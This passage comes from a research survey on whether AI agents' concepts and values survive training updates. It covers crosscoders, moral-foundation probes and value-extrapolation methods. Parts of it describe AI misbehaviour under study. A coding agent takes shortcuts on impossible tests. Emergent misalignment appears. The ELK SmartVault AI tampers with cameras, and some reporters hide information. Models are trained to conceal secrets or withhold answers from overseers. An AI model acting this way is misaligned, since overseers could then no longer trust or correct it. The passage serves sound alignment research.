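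However, a stable cone is weak evidence of a stable boundary. The cones, which also limit activation length, contained about 94% of new examples of their concepts, but they also contained many non-examples. When Tang and colleagues tested the cones for visual concepts on equal numbers of examples and non-examples, only 50% to 55% of what fell inside were examples. A cone that contained everything would score 50%. An update could therefore change which pictures the model treats as dogs without changing the cone for "dog".

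### When the boundary moves

More direct evidence of such shifts comes from *Double Trouble* (2026), which tested whether a second language changed models' English concepts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 small language models from scratch, all with the same design. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German.

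For each pair of models, Mukherjee and colleagues rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell in each model along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individual versus collective. For example, a model that had also learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to red. To allow for chance, they subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different random starting points.

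In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual and English-only models differed by more than this baseline. This held whether the models were matched on the amount of English they had seen or on the number of training steps. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language. The differences were largest in the middle layers and very small in the token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before it uses context.

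Comparing nearest neighbours would barely have detected this. The difference between the models in each concept's 25 nearest neighbours was only 0.015 above the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Two models can therefore match on which concepts are similar and still differ on whether a wedding dress is more red or white. If an agent's goal had a cut-off between red and white, some things would fall on different sides of it in the two models.

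The experiment was limited to models with 310 million parameters and a single random starting point for each bilingual condition. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers changed. Since they trained every model from scratch, their result is more relevant to replacing a model than to updating one.

Fine-tuning can shift concepts too, sometimes for the better. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini how strongly people experience concepts through each of six senses and five kinds of bodily action. They then fine-tuned it on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with people. The original model gave "shouter" fairly similar ratings across the senses and actions,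 while the fine-tuned one correctly rated it higher for hearing and mouth movements.

The fine-tuning improved some words more than others. The correlation between the words' rankings before and after, from best match to worst, was −0.047, so words that ranked high in the original model were no more likely than others to rank high afterwards. A version fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about the senses kept much more of the original ranking, with a correlation of 0.656, but its average score barely improved.

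This doesn't contradict the stability of Tulu 3. Wu and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of rating they tested, so a large change is unsurprising. They also measured its answers rather than its activations, so the model may have learned to report what it already represented. Still, the experiment shows why a designer shouldn't always try to preserve an agent's old concepts. If the agent is supposed to avoid what people find loud, and an update brings its idea of loudness closer to theirs, the new concept serves the designer's purpose better.

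### Comparing two models' features directly

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so it can find changes in concepts that nobody has labelled. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the original Gemma 2 2B, called the base model, with the version that Google had trained to chat. For each input, every feature *i* has one strength *f*ᵢ, which both models share, and a separate direction in each model:

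base activation ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(base) + *b*(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(chat) + *b*(chat).

A concept seems to be shared by both models if its feature's direction has about the same length in each, and new if that length is zero in the base model.

Minder and colleagues found that many of these apparently new concepts were an artefact of training. The original crosscoders were trained with a penalty on each feature equal to its strength times the sum of the lengths of its directions in the two models. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together. A shared feature with strength 1 and length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2. The two separate features also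 have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues scaled each chat-only feature to fit the base model's activations as well as possible, then did the same for the chat model. The ratio of the two scales is near 0 if the feature is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. The original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a version of this test. The researchers then trained another crosscoder that drops the penalty and keeps only a limited number of the strongest features, so splitting a concept in two uses two of those places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed, including features for false statements by the user and for several reasons to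 refuse a request.

A designer who relied on the original method could have concluded that chat training had replaced a concept when the base model had it all along. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the improved method that matters even more here, which is that it can't identify a boundary shift because it can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different cases. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

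The two models in a crosscoder need not have the same design. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. In this setting, the usual mistake is to overestimate what the models share. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) similarly found that the standard method overestimates shared features when the models' activations differ a lot. The method counted 18,940 of about 23,000 features as shared, but no clear gap separated shared from model-specific features, so the count depends on the chosen cutoff.

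Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. The reserved features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The shared part matched the models well enough to transfer a steering direction for flattery from Llama to Qwen. In a test on artificial data, where they knew which concepts belonged to only one model, reserving features found more of these concepts but usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as belonging to one model. They accept this trade-off because they would rather have false alarms than miss a dangerous difference. For someone checking whether a valued concept has survived, a false alarm means concluding that it is gone when it is still there.

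### Would the agent still pursue the same thing?

A frozen probe can fail after an update even though the network still uses the concept as before, because the network's later layers can adapt to changes in the earlier ones and the probe cannot. If an update changes how the network encodes a concept, a goal that a designer has defined over a fixed direction changes immediately, but a goal that depends on how the network's own layers use the concept may be unaffected. The goal can also change while the concept survives, as when a model still recognises personal information perfectly after an update but stops protecting it.

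Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, come closest to linking changes in a model's concepts to changes in its behaviour. They trained four models on maths and programming, and tracked the models' internal directions for seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). They also tested the models' behaviour before and after training. Fine-tuning on example solutions moved the behavioural scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Behaviour tended to change more where the internal directions had changed more, and the strongest correlation was 0.95.

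Even so, changes inside a model only partly predict changes in its behaviour. During fine-tuning, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, shifted early and then partly recovered, while the models' activations kept moving further from their starting point. The tests of corrigibility and power-seeking also measured models' stated preferences between outcomes, not what they would do over a long task.

None of these studies tests whether an agent that acts on a concept would still pursue the same thing after an update. To test this directly, researchers could give an agent a goal, update it on an unrelated task, and compare its choices before and after the update in cases where the right choice depends on which version of the concept it uses. For example, an agent with the goal of preventing injuries might have to choose between preventing one cut and preventing ten cases of sunburn. If it chose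 to prevent the sunburn before the update and the cut afterwards, its goal would probably have changed, even if a probe for "injury" still scored 0.95.

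## How do language models represent moral concepts?

Whether a language model represents a moral concept, whether it represents the concept as people do, and whether it acts on it are separate questions. If a designer wants an agent to avoid cruelty, the agent's model may have an internal direction that separates cruel acts from others but still classify friendly teasing as cruel, which most people don't. Or it may classify every case as people do and still act cruelly. Researchers have measured these representations in some detail, but they know much less about how the representations affect what a model does.

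### Locating moral concepts

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists trace moral judgements to several basic concerns, which they call moral foundations. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory holds that people condemn all wrongs because they see harm in them.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in seven open base models and the seven assistants that developers had made from them. For each foundation, they took the mean difference in activations between about 200 short scenarios and contrasting ones, such as breaches of mere convention. They then tested this direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

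In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated posts labeled with that foundation from comparison posts. The models had therefore learned these categories from ordinary text, before anyone trained them to behave well. But the separation was small, with a typical gap of 0.39 standard deviations even for authority, the clearest foundation. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random post about authority would outscore a random comparison post only 61% of the time. For loyalty, the weakest foundation, the figure would be 57%. Directions of the same kind reached up to 89% for truthfulness and sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The moral directions had a harder test because they came from tidy scenarios and had to work on informal posts. Even so, the results are better evidence that models distinguish the foundations than that they draw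 the boundaries where people do.

The sparse autoencoder features closest to the foundations were also concentrated in different layers depending on the model: around layers 15 to 19 in two Llama models, in both early and late layers of a Qwen2.5 model, and in the final layers of a larger Qwen3 model. In one Llama model, care split into features for physical suffering and emotional distress, though such splits can depend on the autoencoder. Turning a base model into an assistant made care much easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

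### The same concept in different models

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) extended this method to 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, in five languages, with the same characters and setting on both sides. The direction for compassion is the mean difference between the stories about compassion and those about cruelty.

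Two directions built from separate halves of the stories were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.994. Directions built from only eight stories per side could already tell new stories apart well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. A designer who checks only that a direction detects compassion may therefore have one that differs substantially from the direction more stories would give.

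Scherbakov and colleagues compared how models relate concepts to one another. For each concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by similarity to it in one model and checked whether another model gave the same order. Across Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the median rank correlation was 0.987, where 1 means an identical order. Social dispositions such as active listening scored above 0.994, while "working backward from the goal" scored 0.896.

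This is the best evidence so far that models of different families organise moral and social concepts in similar ways, but the test conditions made agreement more likely. The three models were of similar size and were given the same stories. Word counts alone were usually enough to distinguish the two sides of a pair, so shared vocabulary may explain some of the agreement. It probably doesn't explain all the agreement, because replacing the 60 most distinctive words left the direction nearly unchanged for eight of the ten concepts tested. The largest change was for "utilitarian push", whose new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original.

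A direction also depends on the opposite that the researcher chooses. Contrasting honesty with deception gives a different direction from contrasting honesty with tact, and an agent that pursued the second might simply become blunt. Reproducing a direction in another model doesn't help if the researcher chose the wrong opposite.

### When moral goodness leaks into other judgements

A single axis, running roughly from bad to good, accounts for nearly a quarter of the total variation across Scherbakov and colleagues' directions. This axis partly overlaps with the direction that separates five-star product reviews from one-star ones. People also use the word "good" for deeds, products and sentences, but they rarely confuse moral goodness with grammatical correctness.

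In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish how moral an action is from how grammatical a sentence is or how much an object costs. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the morality of the actions and the grammar of the sentences on scales from −10 to 10, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05. A second set of sentences varied the price of an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

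Many models gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about bad deeds. Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence with an error about funding clean water. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed what they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with moral ratings | Price ratings: correlation with real prices | Price ratings: correlation with moral ratings |
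|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Moral content affected the models' ratings of grammar, but grammatical errors and prices hardly changed their moral ratings, which closely matched people's. So an agent with the goal of acting well would not be distracted by grammar, but an agent with the goal of writing grammatically might improve its score by making a report of a crime more pleasant.

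The evidence about prices is weaker. Cho and colleagues didn't ask people to estimate prices, so we don't know how much a good deed would affect their estimates. The scale also ran from about $0 to over $1,000,000, which puts a $25 watch and a $450 one in almost the same place.

The correlation in the grammar result was still 0.40 in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers chose sentences that were equally predictable at each level of grammar. They did this because bad deeds and bad grammar are both unusual in text, so the models might have been reacting to unusual sentences. The researchers suspect that the correlation comes from the many uses of "good" in ordinary language. Base models had the same overlap in their activations as assistants, so the overlap doesn't require training with human feedback.

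To measure the overlap, Cho and colleagues found directions for moral, grammatical and economic value and scored each sentence along them. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, moral and grammatical scores correlated at 0.75. Moral and economic scores correlated positively in an early layer (0.37) but strongly negatively in a middle layer (−0.80), so the model can't be using a single axis of goodness for everything. They also tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In OpenAI's embedding model, scores along the grammar direction correlated far more strongly with people's moral ratings (0.68) than with their grammar ratings (0.14). The model may entangle grammar with morality, or the direction may never have represented grammar properly.

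They then interfered with the moral direction *d* while a model was rating sentences, replacing each activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − α(*d*·*x*)*d*,

where *d* has length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the moral component, but this gave unreliable results, so they set α to 2, which reverses it. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the reversal reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also improved the grammar ratings, and at the best layer it raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of animals' sizes, which served as a control, did not change in the same way.

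The experiment is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements, but the mechanism is unclear. If the model simply added a share of the moral component to its grammar rating, reversing that component should have biased the rating equally in the opposite direction. Later layers may have partly undone the reversal. The repair would also work poorly for an agent that needs its moral judgement while it writes.

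The leak nearly disappears in the strongest models. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that "good" is only a convergent abstraction, but rating sentences puts no optimisation pressure on the concept.

### Do models weigh moral concerns as people do?

A model can distinguish between moral concerns but weigh them differently than people do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares 21 models' ratings of 116 short descriptions of behaviour, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. In one description, about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

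The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty (a sixth foundation in this version of the theory) more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. At almost every provider, larger and more capable models were further from the human average, mainly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority.

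Kirgis calls the results preliminary. They rest on one human survey and a small set of questions, and the models, which include GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The average American is also a questionable standard. Liberals in the United States, like the larger models, give relatively more weight to care and fairness, so these models may have moved towards liberals rather than away from people in general. A model that rates disloyalty as less important than most people do may still have an accurate concept of disloyalty.

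### Do a model's values change with the language?

If a model's moral priorities changed when someone wrote to it in Chinese, a goal that a designer had tested in English might fail in other languages. Two studies seem to disagree about whether a model's moral priorities change with the language.

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The models read each dilemma in English or Chinese and wrote out their reasoning in either language. For the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of narrators a model blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, about twice the effect of changing the language of the dilemma.

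To find out what had changed, the researchers had language models score how prominent each moral consideration was in each dilemma. They then fitted an equation for every model and combination of languages:

log [P(blame) / (1 − P(blame))] = β₀ + Σ β_d *m*_d.

Here *m*_d is the score for consideration *d*, β_d is its effect on the verdict, and β₀ is the model's general severity. Across languages, β₀ shifted, but the order of the seven effects stayed similar, with a mean Spearman rank correlation of 0.88. Swapping three pairs of neighbours in a list of seven gives a correlation of 0.89, so the order still varied somewhat.

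A change in severity (β₀) affects every option alike. An agent that always picks the least blameworthy option would therefore make the same choice, but an agent that refuses to do anything it considers wrong would start to refuse different things.

Stable averages can also hide changes in particular cases. The models changed their verdicts in 16% to 37% of cases, counting for each model only the collection it handled less consistently. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model prioritized equality and condemned the parents in English, but prioritized loyalty and supported them in Chinese.

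*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of a shared value structure across six languages. The study used dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged independently, and those speakers' answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations. The importance people gave to care did not reliably predict the models' choices in any language. Fairness had a negative effect in English and a positive one in Spanish, and no foundation had a reliable effect in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

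| | Li and colleagues | Farid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English and Chinese | Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish |
| Models compared | Nine reasoning models | 13 open models |
| What the model decides | Whether the narrator behaved badly | Which action to take |
| What the researchers use to predict the decision | Moral considerations in the dilemma | Moral values of the people who judged it |
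| Evidence of stability | The effects keep the same order | The same values have reliable effects in each language |

The difference in predictors probably explains much of the disagreement. A dilemma about a sick child involves care no matter how its human judges answered a questionnaire. A model may have stable values of its own even if their answers don't predict its choice. The result is better evidence for another of Farid and colleagues' conclusions, that models don't adopt the values of the people whose language they are using. The explanations written by one of their strongest models also support this conclusion, since they reasoned most often about consequences in every language except Hindi, where they reasoned most often about duty.

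In a test closer to Li and colleagues', Farid and colleagues also predicted verdicts from the moral vocabulary of translated dilemmas. In English, Chinese and Russian, words about care and fairness made a model more likely to permit an action, and words about the other three foundations made it less likely. Arabic, Hindi and Spanish each had a different pattern. The stability that Li and colleagues found between English and Chinese may therefore not extend to other languages.

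Models' internal representations of moral concepts seem to vary less across languages than their judgments do. When Scherbakov and colleagues left one language out while building their directions, the directions still separated that language's stories almost perfectly. Mandarin stories shifted the directions slightly, by about a tenth of the directions' length. A model can therefore recognise the same concept in two languages and still judge more harshly in one of them.

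### From judging to acting

Ratings and verdicts show how a model judges, but not whether its judgement affects anything else it does. Yu and colleagues took a step towards testing this by steering models. Steering a model towards a moral foundation made it endorse that foundation more strongly on a questionnaire, and steering it away weakened the endorsement. Endorsement changed almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Assistant training made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as sensitive to steering, but made the Qwen models two to four times less sensitive.

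The directions therefore influence the models' answers, but questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how models behave. Farid and colleagues put their own questionnaire results in an appendix because earlier research had found such answers unreliable.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured activity along their directions while models worked as coding agents on tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. In Llama-3.1-8B, activity along a direction for accepting shortcuts rose when the agent ran the tests and fell when it went back to writing code. The timing is suggestive, but the researchers warn that such activity can reflect a closely related concept instead, and they did not test whether the direction affected the agent's decisions.

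Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harm, such as writing insecure code, starts to do other harmful things, such as giving malicious advice. Cho and colleagues suggest that this happens because models already represent different kinds of badness close together, but they have not yet tested the idea. If they are right, developers could change how an agent treats people by training it on something that seems unrelated to morality.

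## How could an agent's values be made to survive a change of concepts?

Further training can change an agent's concepts, and so can a discovery like Damour's about jade, so the agent needs a method for carrying its values over to the new concepts. Researchers have proposed five main approaches, which designers could combine, but none is reliable yet.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
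|---|---|---|---|
| Stay uncertain | Several possible translations of the old value | A choice that takes all of them into account | One extreme translation can decide everything, and caution can waste new knowledge |
| Extrapolate the concept | Labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new | Several candidate goals for a person to choose from | It can't separate features that have always gone together |
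| Learn a translator | The agent's world model and people's answers to easy questions | Answers to hard questions in people's own terms | It may learn to predict what people would believe |
| Use natural latents | A model of several observables | A variable that other models must also contain | It leaves out any value that depends on something else |
| Let the valuer decide | The person's judgement about how to extend the value | A goal the person accepts | The agent can influence the judgement |

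### Staying uncertain among translations

An agent that learns that jade is two minerals can average over several translations of its goal instead of choosing one. The valuations (10, 10), (100, 0) and (1, 11) for a unit of jadeite and a unit of nephrite all fitted the old value of jade. Suppose the agent gives each valuation a weight of one-third, and making a unit of either stone takes the same resources. A unit of jadeite is then worth (10 + 100 + 1)/3 = 37 on average, and a unit of nephrite (10 + 0 + 11)/3 = 7, so the agent makes only jadeite.

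The second valuation, (100, 0), causes this result. Without it, the averages would be 5.5 and 10.5, and the agent would make only nephrite. Even if the agent gave that valuation a weight of 5% and split the rest equally among the others, it would still make only jadeite. A translation with large numbers can therefore control the agent's choices even when there is little reason to believe it.

A cautious agent could instead maximise the worst case. If a fraction *x* of its output is jadeite, the average unit is worth 10, 100*x* and 11 − 10*x* under the three valuations. All three equal 10 when *x* is one tenth, but the second falls below 10 if *x* is smaller, and the third does if *x* is larger. The agent therefore makes one unit of jadeite for every nine of nephrite, which guarantees it an average of 10 per unit.

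This is the mixture in which the two stones occurred before anyone could tell them apart. By the averaging rule, every valuation that keeps jade at 10 also values this mixture at 10, including valuations nobody has thought of. Any other mixture is worth less than 10 under at least one of these valuations. A cautious agent will therefore keep to the conditions in which it formed its concept.

Staying in those conditions is sensible if a mistake would be disastrous, but the agent may give up much of the value it could have produced. If its designer cared only about jadeite, the agent gives up 90 of a possible 100 on every unit. The guarantee also fails if the agent can no longer produce the old mixture, or if jade should not have kept its old value. And the old mixture doesn't show how to value something it never contained, such as dyed quartz.

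Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that an agent start with a very conservative rule, such as a smooth minimum (a softened worst case), and adopt a better one as it learns how people weigh such risks. The essay also proposes a test for when candidate goals have diverged enough to matter. The test takes the best score the agent could get on each goal separately, averages those scores, and compares the result with the best score it can get on the average of the goals. For jade, the first figure is (10 + 100 + 11)/3, or about 40.3, and the second is 37.

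The gap of 3.3 is also the average amount per unit that the agent would gain from a truthful answer about which valuation is right. It is small because the extreme valuation largely determines the average. An agent that asked for help only when the gap was large might therefore make jadeite without asking, though a unit of it is worth only 1 under the third valuation. An agent that cared only about the worst case would have no reason to ask, because it is guaranteed 10 without an answer and would still get 10 after the least favourable answer, (10, 10).

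### Extrapolating the concept

The jade calculation started with a list of possible translations, and Armstrong has also worked on how an agent could produce such a list. He calls it "model splintering" when the features behind a concept stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" when the concept is extended to the new conditions. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police AI that learned to define death as the heart stopping, and so would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The paper argues that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, so any of them can splinter.

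They define a good extrapolation as one that preserves as much of the concept's meaning as possible, but this definition doesn't determine which part to preserve. Armstrong accepts that there may be several answers. On the podcast AXRP, he says that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car, whereas the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth.

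He proposes that the agent use new, unlabelled data to work out which answers it needs to consider. Suppose each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and in training the two always match. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit equally well, so there are hundreds of possible rules. If the agent later sees many images with a zero above a one, it should consider one rule based on the top digit and another based on the bottom digit. If it instead sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should consider a different pair of rules.

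Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, built the HappyFaces benchmark to test this ability. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to use both sets of images to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then say which one they wanted.

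The task is harder when few of the unlabelled images have a mismatch. The company's method averaged 92.5% accuracy when 10% of them did. The baseline is 75%, because an algorithm that learned only to read the words and used that rule for both classifiers would get one always right and the other right half the time. One reader objected that the benchmark tests sorting images into groups more than extending a concept. That seems fair, since its designers had already decided that there were two features to find.

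*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an agent that acts. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fitted the rewards equally well. The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. In one test level, the agent went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

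A second agent used Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, compared what it saw with its training data, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. In one version, a person looked at a typical image for each goal and chose the coin. In the "prudent" version, the agent instead maximised the average of the two goals.

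| Agent | Guidance about the goal in the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | None | 55.50% |
| Standard | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | None | 65.42% |
| ACE | One choice between two images | 71.70% |

The random agent shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. The standard agent got the coin 3.6 percentage points more often than the random agent, and the ACE agent got it 16.2 points more often. The ACE agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent got stuck, which is good evidence that its goal had changed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also had extra training on the new levels, which may explain a little of its advantage. ACE is proprietary, and the paper reports results for only this game.

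Averaging the two goals worked reasonably well because an agent can often pick up the coin on its way to the right. Averaging is much riskier for the agent that makes jade, because it has to make less of one stone to make more of the other.

A simpler solution for CoinRun is to vary the coin's position more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that this made agents less likely to ignore the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them in any position. However, this solution requires the designer to realise in advance that the coin's position matters. For example, someone training an agent on "death" in 1900 would not have included patients on ventilators.

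Every method needs some variation between training environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the misleading feature relates to the right one in the same way in every training environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which is which. It also predicts that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones. Partial correlation is less of a problem. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5, and another method kept working until the correlation was complete.

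Armstrong does not claim that concept extrapolation must succeed. He points out that people extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which its writers did not intend, and that other extensions have gone badly. The three components of the problem are noticing that a situation is new in a way that affects values, working out which concepts are relevant, and extending the values correctly. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) still lists solutions to these components among the planned outputs of a research programme.

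### Learning a translator

On AXRP, Armstrong also discusses an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its data is to produce such videos. The goal of having actual people be happy fits slightly less well, but Armstrong believes a system with a good world model could easily find it once someone had ruled out the first. He says he has not proved this.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a similar problem. It describes a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI has a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and the AI searches for actions that produce such forecasts. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would look just as good. But to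 predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere.

The researchers therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so these have to serve as the training data. Two very different reporters would do equally well on them:

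- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the person thinks only of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports the matching category.
- The human simulator passes on only the actions and the video, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

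Both reporters give the same answers when people understand what is happening. When a robber has fooled the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people misjudge 20 of 10,000 training videos, the simulator matches all 10,000 of their answers and the translator only 9,980, so training favours the simulator.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* connects this with the search for a translation map. An algorithm that looks for any map from the AI's model to the person's may find one that translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else with the person's own guesses. De Blanc's method has the same weakness because it compares models by their predictions. More cameras would make robbery harder, but a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool the added cameras too.

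In early 2022, the researchers' organisation offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each. Four of the families are:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
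|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The simulator always gives the same answer for the same video | It could use that state to choose at random among answers that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that are useful for predicting people | The simulator must contain a model of a person | It could contain that model in a scrambled form |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | True answers contain useful information | It could hide the information in its phrasing, or in answers that people can't check |
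| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | If a robber puts up a fake picture faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | The predictor's own state may not change smoothly, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence |

These counterexamples show that each strategy could fail, not that it would fail in a typical trained model. Some depend on further pessimistic assumptions, for example that scrambling a simulator is still easier than translating. The researchers look for methods with no counterexample because they want one that works in the worst case. A method that fails this standard may still be useful.

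Experiments since then have been moderately encouraging. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Even then, probes could often read the correct answer from the models' middle-layer activations. In 2025, other researchers trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying they knew it. They then compared ways of extracting the secret.

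In these tests, the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and the hidden facts were easy for people to understand. A designer who needs a reporter for a more capable system would not know the hidden facts in advance. Finke and Bhatnagar (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that existing test models fall short in several ways. They trained models to find security flaws but to withhold the solution when the overseer seemed not to know it. Their strongest model resisted attempts to extract its knowledge much better than earlier ones did, and it could still find the flaws. This gives researchers a more realistic test for extraction methods, but does not provide a method that passes it.

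*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes such a method. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, so that the model learns how the preferred answer changes as the evaluator improves. In use, the model answers as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But no one can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model might instead learn to report what a very attentive person would believe, which would make it a better human simulator but still a human simulator.

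Even a perfect translator would solve only part of the problem. The SmartVault's owner knows what it means for a diamond to be in the vault, so every question has an answer in the owner's terms. A jade collector could use a translator to find out which of their stones are jadeite, but they still wouldn't know how much to value jadeite.

### Attaching values to natural latents

A designer could reduce the need for translation by choosing targets that any good model is likely to contain. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a trained system comes to represent human values accurately, designers could build a fairly simple optimiser that points to that representation. The essay describes this as a possible stage in a plan for building safe superintelligence, but far from sufficient on its own.

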